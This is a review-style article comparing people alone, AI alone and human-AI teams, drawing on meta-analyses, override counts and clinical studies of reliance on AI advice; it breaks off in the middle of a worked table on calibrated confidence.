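# When AI working alone beats people and AI working together: accuracy, speed, fatigue, cost, and the case for keeping people involved

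## Person alone, AI alone, or both: what is being compared

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do many of the same jobs, such as reading a scan, forecasting sales, answering a customer or writing a program. Whoever is responsible for a job can give it to a person, the AI, or both. Researchers in computing, medicine and management run experiments to compare these options. The combination often does not come out ahead. Many people would expect it to, as the management scholar Thomas Malone remarks in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

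### Hotel reviews and birds

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to sort hotel reviews into genuine and invented ones. Other workers named the birds in photographs. Some had no help, and some saw an AI's answer next to each item. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the share of correct answers:

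| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Naming birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Help from the AI raised the review readers' score from 55% to 69%. This is augmentation, in which the person with AI does better than the person alone. But the readers would have scored 73% by copying the AI every time, so using their own judgement lowered their score by four points. The bird result is complementarity, which many papers call synergy, in which the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If H, A and T are the scores of the person, the AI and the two together, augmentation requires T > H, and complementarity requires T > max(H, A).

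Cabrera and colleagues simulated the AI in this experiment by supplying mock answers at a fixed accuracy. Each worker judged 30 items. The mock AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five hard items in one group, and one of the five in another. That is 22 out of 30, or 73%, although workers were told it was 90% accurate. The hard items were reviews that were very short or full of exclamation marks, and photos of look-alike wrens and woodpeckers in the bird task. The team scores in the table match a condition in which workers also read, on each hard item, how often the AI got that type right.

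That warning should have helped the review readers a lot. A review is either genuine or invented, so a worker who knows that the AI is right only 20% of the time on some type of review can take the opposite answer and expect to be right 80% of the time. Copying the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversing it on the hard ones gives 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any reviews. The workers got 69%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the workers did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong, whereas with one pair of woodpeckers they could check the answer by looking at the picture. Vaccaro and colleagues guess, more generally, that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at deciding when to trust it.

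The experimenters chose the AI's 73% accuracy, so these results don't measure how well AI detects fake reviews. The bird result is also less certain than the 90% suggests, because each condition had about 25 people and the 95% confidence interval for the gain over unaided workers ran from zero to 16 points. On a third task, classifying satellite images, unaided people already scored around 90% and the AI's answers brought no significant gain.

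### The arm that many studies leave out

A three-arm comparison measures the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, people judging reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, while the AI alone was 73% accurate. The first two figures show that the AI helps people judge reviews, and a reader who saw only those might conclude that a hotel site should employ people to work with the AI. The third shows that the site would get more accurate judgments from the AI alone. Without an AI-only arm, a study can establish augmentation, meaning that people do better with the AI than without it, but not whether the person was needed.

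Vaccaro and colleagues found that this gap is common in research on generative AI, which produces text and images. They also defend the two-arm study when law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the task to the AI. The only choice then is whether the person should have the AI's help.

Even in a study with all three arms, the "human-only" arm may include help from software. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares people, a language model and the two together at managing stock. Averaged over three test instances, the team scored 0.534 and the better of the other two arms 0.484, a gain of about 10%. But the people in the "human-only" arm already had a recommendation from a conventional ordering algorithm, and so did the language model in the AI-only arm. The person and the language model complemented each other when both had that recommendation, but the comparison doesn't show how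 a person with no software would have done.

An AI-only arm can also lose because the AI lacks a fact and has no one to ask. In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same airline task at several levels of human involvement. A customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flight a day later, but does not mention the cabin at first. Working alone, the AI changes the booking without asking and keeps the original business cabin. When it can ask the customer questions, it gets the booking right. When the customer leads and the AI assists, the booking is also right but takes 50% more turns. Across six domains, making the human an equal partner rescued up to 65.4% of the tasks that the AI had failed alone, while giving the human more authority than that brought diminishing and sometimes negative returns.

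The airline example is good evidence for asking the customer about the cabin, but weaker evidence for having an employee work with the AI, because an order form with a box for the cabin might have worked just as well.

### Five ways of working

"Together" covers several arrangements. In order of declining human involvement, the choices are these:

| Way of working | Who does what | Everyday example |
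|---|---|---|
| Person only | A person does the whole task | A teacher marks essays by hand |
| Person with AI advice | The AI suggests and the person decides | A driver looks at the route an app proposes, then picks a road |
| Person approving AI output | The AI does the work and a person accepts or rejects it before use | A clerk reads a reply that an AI has drafted and presses "send" |
| Cases divided between them | Each whole case goes to the AI or to a person | A bank's software clears ordinary card payments and passes odd ones to a fraud analyst |
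| AI only | The AI does the task from start to finish, and no person changes or approves the result before use | A spam filter discards junk mail that nobody looks at |

Advice and approval are forms of collaboration, since a person and an AI both contribute to the same piece of work. Routing is different because it divides the cases between them, so the fraud analyst never sees the payments that the software clears. Machine-learning researchers call one form of routing learning to defer. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which a model learned to classify images and also to estimate how a person would classify them. The model kept the images on which it was more confident than it predicted the person would be, and passed on the rest. Dividing the images this way gave 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Few researchers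 have tested routing. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, a person made the final decision after input from the AI.

Human approval can easily turn into AI-only execution without anyone noticing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes an "approver", whom the software consults when it fails or reaches a risky step, from an "observer", who can read the activity log and press an emergency stop. The observer belongs under AI-only execution, because nobody approves the result before it takes effect. The approver is harder to classify, and the paper lists as an open problem how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals". A firm still pays a clerk who presses "send" on four hundred drafts without reading them, but the clerk adds almost nothing to accuracy.

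Older schemes divide the range from manual work to full automation into more levels. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Irons and colleagues use three modes, including "augmentation", in which an AI informs a person who then decides. Vaccaro and colleagues use the same word for a result, where a person does better with the AI than without it. A person who does worse after getting an AI's advice is therefore still an example of augmentation under the first definition, but not under the second.

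*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) similarly mixes method with result. Its Human Agency Scale has five levels, from an AI agent that handles everything to one that cannot function without continuous human involvement. The middle level is defined as an equal partnership "outperforming either alone", which is complementarity and has to be measured. In a survey of 1,500 American workers about their own tasks, this level was the most often wanted in 45% of occupations. The survey recorded what workers think effective work would need, but did not test whether the partnership outperforms either alone.

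### Putting unlike studies on one scale

Experiments in this field score different things: percent correct, minutes taken, marks out of seven. To average across them, researchers express each difference in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely individual scores scatter around their mean. Take 20 people who work unaided and average 60 correct answers out of 100, and 20 others who have AI advice and average 66, with a standard deviation of 12 in both groups. The difference is 6/12, or 0.5. Statisticians call this Cohen's *d*, and in small samples it tends to come out too large. Hedges' *g* corrects it, by a formula that Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, sets out:

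g = (M₁ − M₂) / SD × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, SD is the standard deviation pooled over both groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 40 people the correction is 1 − 3/151, or 0.98, so g is 0.49.

If the AI alone averages 72 on that test, with the same scatter and number of trials, the people with advice have a g of −0.49 against it. The same team's answers can therefore give a positive or negative g, depending on the baseline. Averaging over 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues also found a positive g against the person alone and a negative g against the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

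By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and points out that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides would have large consequences even with an effect of only 0.1. The size of g also depends on how widely people's scores vary. If the spread in the example had been 6 points instead of 12, the same six extra correct answers would have given a g twice as large. Anyone deciding whether to employ a reviewer therefore needs to know the number of extra correct answers as well as g.

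### What an accuracy score leaves out

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) write complementarity as a score that equals 1 if the team's error is lower than both the person's error alone and the AI's error alone, and 0 otherwise. They object to treating that score as the gold standard.

Their most basic complaint is that the score can be computed only from past cases with known right answers and a record of the answers that the person, the AI and the team each gave. A doctor seeing a patient doesn't yet have the right answer, and if she did, she would not need the AI. An old score may also no longer apply once the developer updates the AI or the person learns from using it.

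The score is also relative, so a team that is right 40% of the time passes if the person and the AI are each right only 35% of the time alone. A person who always defers to an AI that makes no mistakes gets everything right but fails the test, because the team can't do better than the AI alone. A team can also pass overall while doing worse for some group of patients or applicants.

Then there is the price. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory where software compares the voice on a robbery call with a suspect's. An expert examiner and the software usually agree, and working together improves only slightly on the better of them. Each extra round of checking takes up the examiner's scarce time, needs documentation that will survive cross-examination, and delays hearings. To capture this they subtract a cost from the gain:

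net gain = (lower of the two separate errors − team's error) − λ × cost of working together

The factor λ (lambda) is the improvement an institution requires for each unit of cost, and a hospital and a classroom may reasonably set it differently. The formula clearly improves on a yes-or-no answer, but it has no term for what the person alone or the AI alone would have cost, which someone choosing between them needs to know.

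The bird and hotel figures show why that matters. Cabrera and colleagues paid two dollars for a 30-item session that lasted about 15 minutes, or roughly seven cents and half a minute per item. At that rate, adding a person to the AI for 100 bird images costs $6.67, takes 50 minutes, and removes 17 errors, at about 40 cents per error. For 100 hotel reviews, the same money and time adds four errors. These estimates are rough, and the experiment can't refine them because the workers took breaks, which made the timings for single items too erratic to use. The sessions were also too short to show how carefully people read the 600th review of the day.

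Some errors also matter more than others. Vaccaro and colleagues cite radiology and bail decisions, where a rare mistake can be extremely harmful, so a person who lowers average accuracy might still be worth including if they catch the worst mistakes. Someone must answer for the result, too. According to Ferrario and colleagues, early work on complementarity did not consider full automation because researchers assumed that AI systems advise and humans remain accountable for the decision. That arrangement may be right for a court or a hospital, but it needs to be justified, and hardly anyone would argue for it in a spam filter.

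When AI working alone is one of the options, one way of working may be cheaper and faster while another makes fewer grave mistakes. An efficiency frontier shows these trade-offs. It includes every way of working for which no alternative is at least as good on all measures and better on at least one. The question is therefore on which measures, for which tasks and at what prices AI alone does best.

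## What the pooled experiments show

Results from a single experiment depend heavily on its task, as the hotel review and bird experiments showed. To find more general patterns, Vaccaro and colleagues did a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the precise ones. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in which people and AI systems worked together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria, which included reporting separate scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Those papers describe 106 experiments, on tasks from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code. Many experiments tested several kinds of help or scored the work in several ways, so the analysis includes 370 effect sizes.

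### The average and its baseline

Vaccaro and colleagues compared each human-AI team with whichever had the higher average score alone, the person or the AI. The teams did worse, with a pooled g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than the person alone, with a g of +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). On a test with a standard deviation of 12 points, the teams' scores would be about three points below the better of the two and about eight points above the person alone.

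This baseline is hard to beat because it uses whichever of the person or the AI scored higher, while a hospital or a shop has to choose before seeing the scores. When the two perform about equally well, chance partly determines which one comes out ahead, and this raises the baseline a little. If the person and AI together are always compared with the AI alone, the average becomes positive, at +0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.62. The pooled experiments therefore show that someone who knew whether the person or the AI was better at a task would, on average, have done better to use that one alone. They don't show that AI alone generally beats a person with AI.

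Vaccaro and colleagues left out each effect size, experiment and paper in turn, and the average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19, so the negative result doesn't depend on a few odd findings. They found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print favourable results, in the comparison with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. In the comparison with the person alone, the less precise experiments tended to have larger gains, so the average of +0.64 may be too high.

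### Who was better alone

The average hides large differences between kinds of task:

| Comparisons | Effect sizes | g against the better of person and AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

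Deciding here means choosing from a set of options or giving a number, and creating content means producing an open-ended response such as a text. The gain for creating content is not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task is.

The split by who was better alone matters most, because it is the widest and accounts for much of the overall average. The average effect was −0.54 when the AI was better and +0.46 when people were better, a gap of one standard deviation. The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons, and weighting the two averages accordingly gives −0.21, close to the pooled figure of −0.23. If researchers had chosen tasks that favoured people half the time, the same calculation would give −0.04. The pooled figure therefore partly reflects which tasks they chose.

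It may also explain why creating content looked better than deciding. The teams creating content beat the AI alone by 1.07 standard deviations and the person alone by 0.52, which suggests that the person alone was roughly half a standard deviation better than the AI alone. The same subtraction for decisions puts the AI ahead by about 0.4. So the content experiments may have gone well simply because the AI systems of the time were poor writers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that creative work combines an inspired part that suits people with a routine part that suits machines. Both explanations may be true, and 34 effect sizes are too few to tell them apart.

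Because of this split, a team that used to beat both of its members may start to lose to the AI alone, even if nobody changes how the team works. This can happen because an AI can improve from one year to the next much faster than the people who work with it. A firm that tested the combination only once would not notice. Comparing people with and without the AI's help would not reveal the problem either, because that comparison tends to show the largest gains on tasks where the person adds least. The AI's help raised people's scores more where the AI was the better of the two (+0.74) than where the person was (+0.40).

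These comparisons are between different experiments, so they can't prove that changing whether the person or the AI is better would turn a gain into a loss on any one task. But of the features Vaccaro and colleagues examined that an organisation can measure in advance, this one separates the gains from the losses most clearly.

### What made no difference

Researchers had put much of their effort into having the AI explain itself or state its confidence, so that people would know when to trust it. In the pooled data, neither had a significant effect. Teams whose AI gave explanations scored −0.25 relative to the better of the person or the AI working alone, and teams without explanations scored −0.21. Teams scored −0.12 when the AI stated its confidence and −0.29 when it didn't. Teams with experts and teams with non-experts both scored −0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers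 might give less attention to explanations and confidence statements, and more to how people and AI divide the work.

Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which is too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative. One tested the image-routing system by Hemmer and colleagues, which beat both the person and the AI. In another, Lee and colleagues had physical therapists review an AI's analysis of a patient and correct it feature by feature. The AI then produced an assessment, which was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI without their corrections and 75% for the therapists alone.

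In the third experiment, Lai and colleagues had an AI summarise online posts and let people edit the summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, well above the AI's 4.7 but below the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. People reviewed the AI's finished answer in this unsuccessful experiment but not in the two successful ones. Three experiments are weak evidence, but they give a reason to test arrangements other than the usual one, in which the AI proposes an answer and a person decides what to do with it.

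### Telling people the right answers

A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn how to work with the AI. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, meaning participants learned the right answer after a case.

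Feedback could matter because it lets people check the AI's explanations. Suppose an AI labels a hotel review fake and gives too many exclamation marks as the reason. A reader who never learns which reviews were fake can't tell whether that is a good reason. With feedback after each review, the reader may notice after 20 reviews that the AI is usually wrong about exclamation marks, and start to overrule it in those cases.

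Berger and colleagues recorded whether each experiment had feedback and compared the results, again using the better of person and AI as the baseline:

| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

The brackets hold 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. Both results with feedback are positive, but both intervals include zero. The evidence that feedback makes a difference is stronger, at least where the AI explained itself. In those experiments, the data made the odds that feedback matters 21 times higher. The odds rose only 2.4-fold across all the experiments, and fell slightly where the AI gave no explanation.

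Explanations went with a clear loss when people had no feedback and a probable gain when they did. Averaging the two hides this, so the conclusion that explanations make no difference is wrong. The −0.23 figure is also weak evidence of a limit on what people and AI can do together, because most of the experiments left out feedback, which people normally need to get better at a task.

Berger and colleagues' analysis leaves the average effect across those experiments at −0.23, and teams still did worse than the AI where the AI was better. It also doesn't show that feedback causes the improvement, because none of the 74 papers compared a group that got feedback with a group that did not. The experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, for instance by using tasks that people find easier to learn. Berger and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding each of the features that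 Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time. The effect kept the same direction in all 12 versions. That is reassuring, but it doesn't replace an experiment that tests feedback directly, which Berger and colleagues also call for.

The most encouraging figure, +0.30, is also based on little data. It comes from 24 effect sizes, and only four of the ten papers with feedback had an AI that gave explanations. For reasons that are not explained, Berger and colleagues count 172 effect sizes with explanations and Vaccaro and colleagues count 142, although both used the same data.

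In one of those four papers, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants with an AI's advice judged whether beer and Amazon reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed 65,840 answers from 1,621 of these people. On average, the teams beat both the person alone and the AI alone, as Bansal and colleagues had reported. But on every item the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it. The gains came almost entirely from people accepting correct advice. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the items as a sample from a larger pool of possible questions, the teams' advantage over the better of the person or the AI alone held for the reviews but not for the law-school questions.

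That doesn't fit well with the idea that these participants had learned to spot the AI's mistakes. Berger and colleagues tested for learning directly in three datasets that recorded answers in order. They found that people came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals. This is useful, but it mainly brings the team's score up towards the AI's. To beat the AI, people also have to learn where it fails. If they learn only to agree, the firm could have had the same accuracy from the AI alone, without paying for people to learn.

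Feedback also requires somebody to know the right answer soon after the decision. A shop can check its sales forecast the next day, but an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Berger and colleagues accept that learning suffers when feedback is late, noisy or missing. Asking a chatbot whether the decision was right doesn't solve the problem. Stefan Herzog, one of the two lead researchers, points out in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot's answers can be wrong and are not independent feedback.

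Working with generative AI doesn't reliably teach people the underlying task either. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) compares programming students who learned with generative AI to those who had traditional teaching. Across ten studies, the difference in learning was g = 0.14, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.47. Knowing when to trust an AI is a different skill, but a programmer who can't read code will struggle to learn it.

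### Old classifiers and new language models

All these results come from AI systems that are now old. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, warn that the figures come from research on mostly simple, classifier-style systems and may not apply to people working with current ones. Of the 370 effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, 198 involved deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, 107 involved simpler statistical models, and 65 came from experiments in which the researchers simulated the AI's answers.

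Teams using the newer technique, deep learning, scored −0.02 against the better of the person or the AI alone, compared with −0.59 for teams using simpler models. Scores also rose over time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. Much of this apparent progress may come from tasks that were harder for the AI, rather than from people and AI learning to work together. Teams beat the person alone by about 0.6 with both techniques, but compared with the AI alone they were 0.32 behind with simpler models and 0.61 ahead with deep learning. People working alone were roughly level with the AI in the deep-learning experiments and far behind it in those with simpler models. The trend over the years has the same pattern. If harder tasks are the explanation, these differences reflect the same effect as the split by whether the person or the AI was better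 alone.

The settings were narrow as well. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online experiments, and 332 of them from single sessions. The person nearly always made the final decision, and only two effect sizes came from a system that acted unless the person vetoed it. The pooled figures therefore mostly describe people taking advice from AI, with little evidence on people approving finished work and almost none on routing each case to either a person or the AI.

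Even for advice, the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Vaccaro and colleagues put the heterogeneity at 97.7%, meaning that nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 1.19, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. In the 315 comparisons that scored decisions by accuracy, the team beat the better of the person or the AI working alone 140 times, or 44%. Someone who knows only the average loss should predict that the team will not do so on a new decision task, but with confidence only a little above 50%. Knowing whether the person or the AI is better alone would make the prediction much more reliable.

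### The newer experiments with generative AI

The same three researchers have now repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a set of AI agents that search for papers, read them, extract the numbers and update the averages as new work appears. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 15,495 records and accepted 420 papers, nearly all of them new since the earlier analysis:

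| Comparison | 2020–2023, mostly older AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 (370 effect sizes) | +0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

Generative AI helps people about as much as the older systems did (interval 0.45 to 0.61), but people and AI working together still do worse than the better of the two alone (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This loss looks larger than it was with the older systems, though the intervals overlap widely. Without eight outlying experiments, the figure for the loss is −0.20.

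Fewer than one in ten of the new effect sizes come from experiments with an AI-only arm. The −0.35 comes from 54 experiments, and researchers may have been more likely to test the AI alone when they expected it to do well. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments will have used models much less capable than those on sale in 2026.

To check the AI agents' work on the meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had another company's model check more. The second model agreed with 90% of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and most of the disagreements on full papers came from papers it couldn't open. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. These samples are small, but the result would hold despite a fair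 number of random mistakes. Mistakes that both models tend to make would be harder to detect.

The newer experiments repeated some of the earlier pattern. The AI raised people's scores by a wide margin where it was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. The older analysis's most favorable result for teams, +0.46, therefore has no clear counterpart in the newer experiments. On creative tasks, people and AI now performed about equally well alone, whereas the older figures suggest that people had been ahead, as one would expect if the AI had caught up.

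In the newer analysis, explanations were now associated with larger gains over the person alone. Dividing the work in advance was associated with better results against both baselines, which supports the hunch from 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the differences as ideas for experiments.

Generative AI also lets people collaborate with it through conversation, which the older experiments rarely allowed. A person can question the AI, point out a mistake or ask it to try another method. Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions,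 Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 points and Llama by 16. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. This is complementarity with the AI as the stronger partner, where the older experiments usually found a loss.

Copying the AI's answers can't explain all of the improvement, because people also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Bansal's participants, in contrast, did worse whenever the AI was wrong. With GPT-4o, people changed a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of the questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6%. Some people were much better than others at working with the AI, and the best problem-solvers were not always the best at this.

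Conversation could plausibly explain the contrast, but the two datasets also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and people weren't randomly assigned to conversation or one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann's participants always worked alone before working with the AI, but the result held when the researchers used another group to check for effects of practice and fatigue.

The AI's room for improvement matters more here. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, missed 29% of these questions, so a human partner could improve the results a lot. Margondai and colleagues note that leading models now score over 90% on some popular question sets. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a partner can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points, and only by correcting more answers than they spoil.

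## Why adding a person can lower accuracy

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 of them wrong, so it is 95.0% accurate. A reviewer then changes 25 of its answers. Ten of the changes correct errors, a fifth of the AI's total, but the other 15 replace correct answers with wrong ones. That leaves 55 errors, and accuracy falls to 94.5%.

### Counting overrides

An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. When a question has only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, so the team is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

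A better AI makes this harder, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to spoil. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the person repairs, and s the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. Then:

team accuracy = a + r(1 − a) − s × a

The team is more accurate than the AI alone when r/s is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 73% of the time, as in the hotel review experiment, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 if the AI is 95% accurate, and 99 if it is 99% accurate. The reviewer in the example overrode 20% of the wrong answers and 1.6% of the right ones, a ratio of about 13. With a 90% accurate AI, the same reviewer would have corrected 20 errors, spoiled 14 correct answers and raised accuracy to 90.6%. So if a firm buys a better AI and keeps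 the same reviewer, the reviewer can begin to lower accuracy. The reviewer's override rates might also change, since the remaining errors may be easier or harder to spot.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, an early chatbot, was right on exactly three of each person's four when asked directly. People were 55% accurate alone and 71% accurate after talking to the AI, which was below the AI's own 75%. They answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the AI had got wrong, but the overall score implies that they also got wrong roughly 100 of the 576 it had got right. They were therefore about twice as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a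 right one, and to match the AI's accuracy they needed to be three times as likely. The 72 slightly overstates how often people corrected the AI themselves, because in 20 of those conversations the AI switched to arguing for the correct answer.

### Too much trust or too little

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a theorem about the override count. It assumes that any answer the person and the AI agree on stands. If the AI is more accurate than the person, complementarity occurs if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrides it. If the person is more accurate, the condition is that the person's first answer is wrong in more than half of the cases where they give way to the AI.

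They checked these conditions against seven clinical studies. In each one, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, then made a final decision. The last two columns count the cases in which a clinician disagreed with the AI and stuck to the first diagnosis:

| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
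| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Clinicians with AI beat both clinicians alone and the AI alone in the last three studies. Those are the three where correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. Clinicians occasionally rejected an answer that they and the AI had both given, but counting those decisions doesn't reverse the result in any row.

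In the four failed studies, clinicians lost far more by rejecting the AI's right advice (under-reliance) than by following its wrong advice (over-reliance), according to counts by Campagner and colleagues. The researchers themselves call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people rely on it so much that they stop correcting its errors. But clinicians who had started with the right answer gave it up for the AI's wrong one in only 14% of cases, while those who had started with a wrong answer kept it in 66% of the cases where the AI was right. Under-reliance caused 1,339 losses and over-reliance 169, and all four teams would have done better by overriding the AI less.

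A simpler explanation for the trap is that when the AI is more accurate than the person, it is right in most disagreements, so anyone who habitually sticks to their own answer will lose more than they gain. The AI was right in 63% of disagreements in the four failed studies and in 43% in the other three. The small-bowel and colitis studies are a good comparison because the AI was about 80% accurate in both. The small-bowel clinicians were, if anything, better at knowing when to keep their own answer. They kept 85% of their right answers and 66% of their wrong ones, while the colitis clinicians kept 78% and 66%. But the small-bowel clinicians started out less accurate than the AI, and their overrides did slightly more harm than good.

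These studies can't show how a stronger AI would affect the same clinicians, because each used different people and a different task. Five of the seven, including all four failures, also used a simulated AI.

However, people do over-rely on AI, and *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports an extreme case. In a series of experiments, the researchers asked people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask an AI.

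The experimenters deliberately gave people wrong advice. They picked details that rarely appear in online text, collected wrong answers from a language model, and showed one to anyone who asked for help. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Offering ten cents for a right answer and charging ten for a wrong one helped only a little. When reminded of these stakes before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

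Marcoccia and colleagues made the AI unreliable so that they could distinguish good judgement from deference. If the AI had usually been right, answering instead of saying "I don't know" would have been sensible. But they did not test an AI that is usually right, so their results give little indication of how large the effect would be with one. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of these questions correctly.

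People using AI did worse than people alone in the film experiment, and worse than the AI alone in the four failed clinical studies. Over-reliance caused the first result but can't by itself cause the second, because someone who copies every AI answer scores as well as the AI. A team does worse than the AI only when people rely on it too little and replace its correct answers with wrong ones. Warning people not to trust the AI too much would have helped the film participants and hurt the clinicians.

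The clinicians were experts who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may be why they kept their own. The film participants were mostly guessing and could ask the AI first. Expertise seems to matter in skin cancer diagnosis too. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) reports that non-experts deferred to wrong advice, while clinicians caught more of the errors.

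### Why confidence doesn't settle disagreements

Asking the person and the AI how sure they are, then following whichever is surer, can lower accuracy. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule of this kind is safe, even when both report their confidence honestly and accurately.

Take a doctor and an AI who each estimate the chance that a patient is ill. Both are calibrated, which means that of the patients to whom they give a 90% chance, 90% really are ill. A made-up example with 150 patients shows what can go wrong:

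| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 10 |

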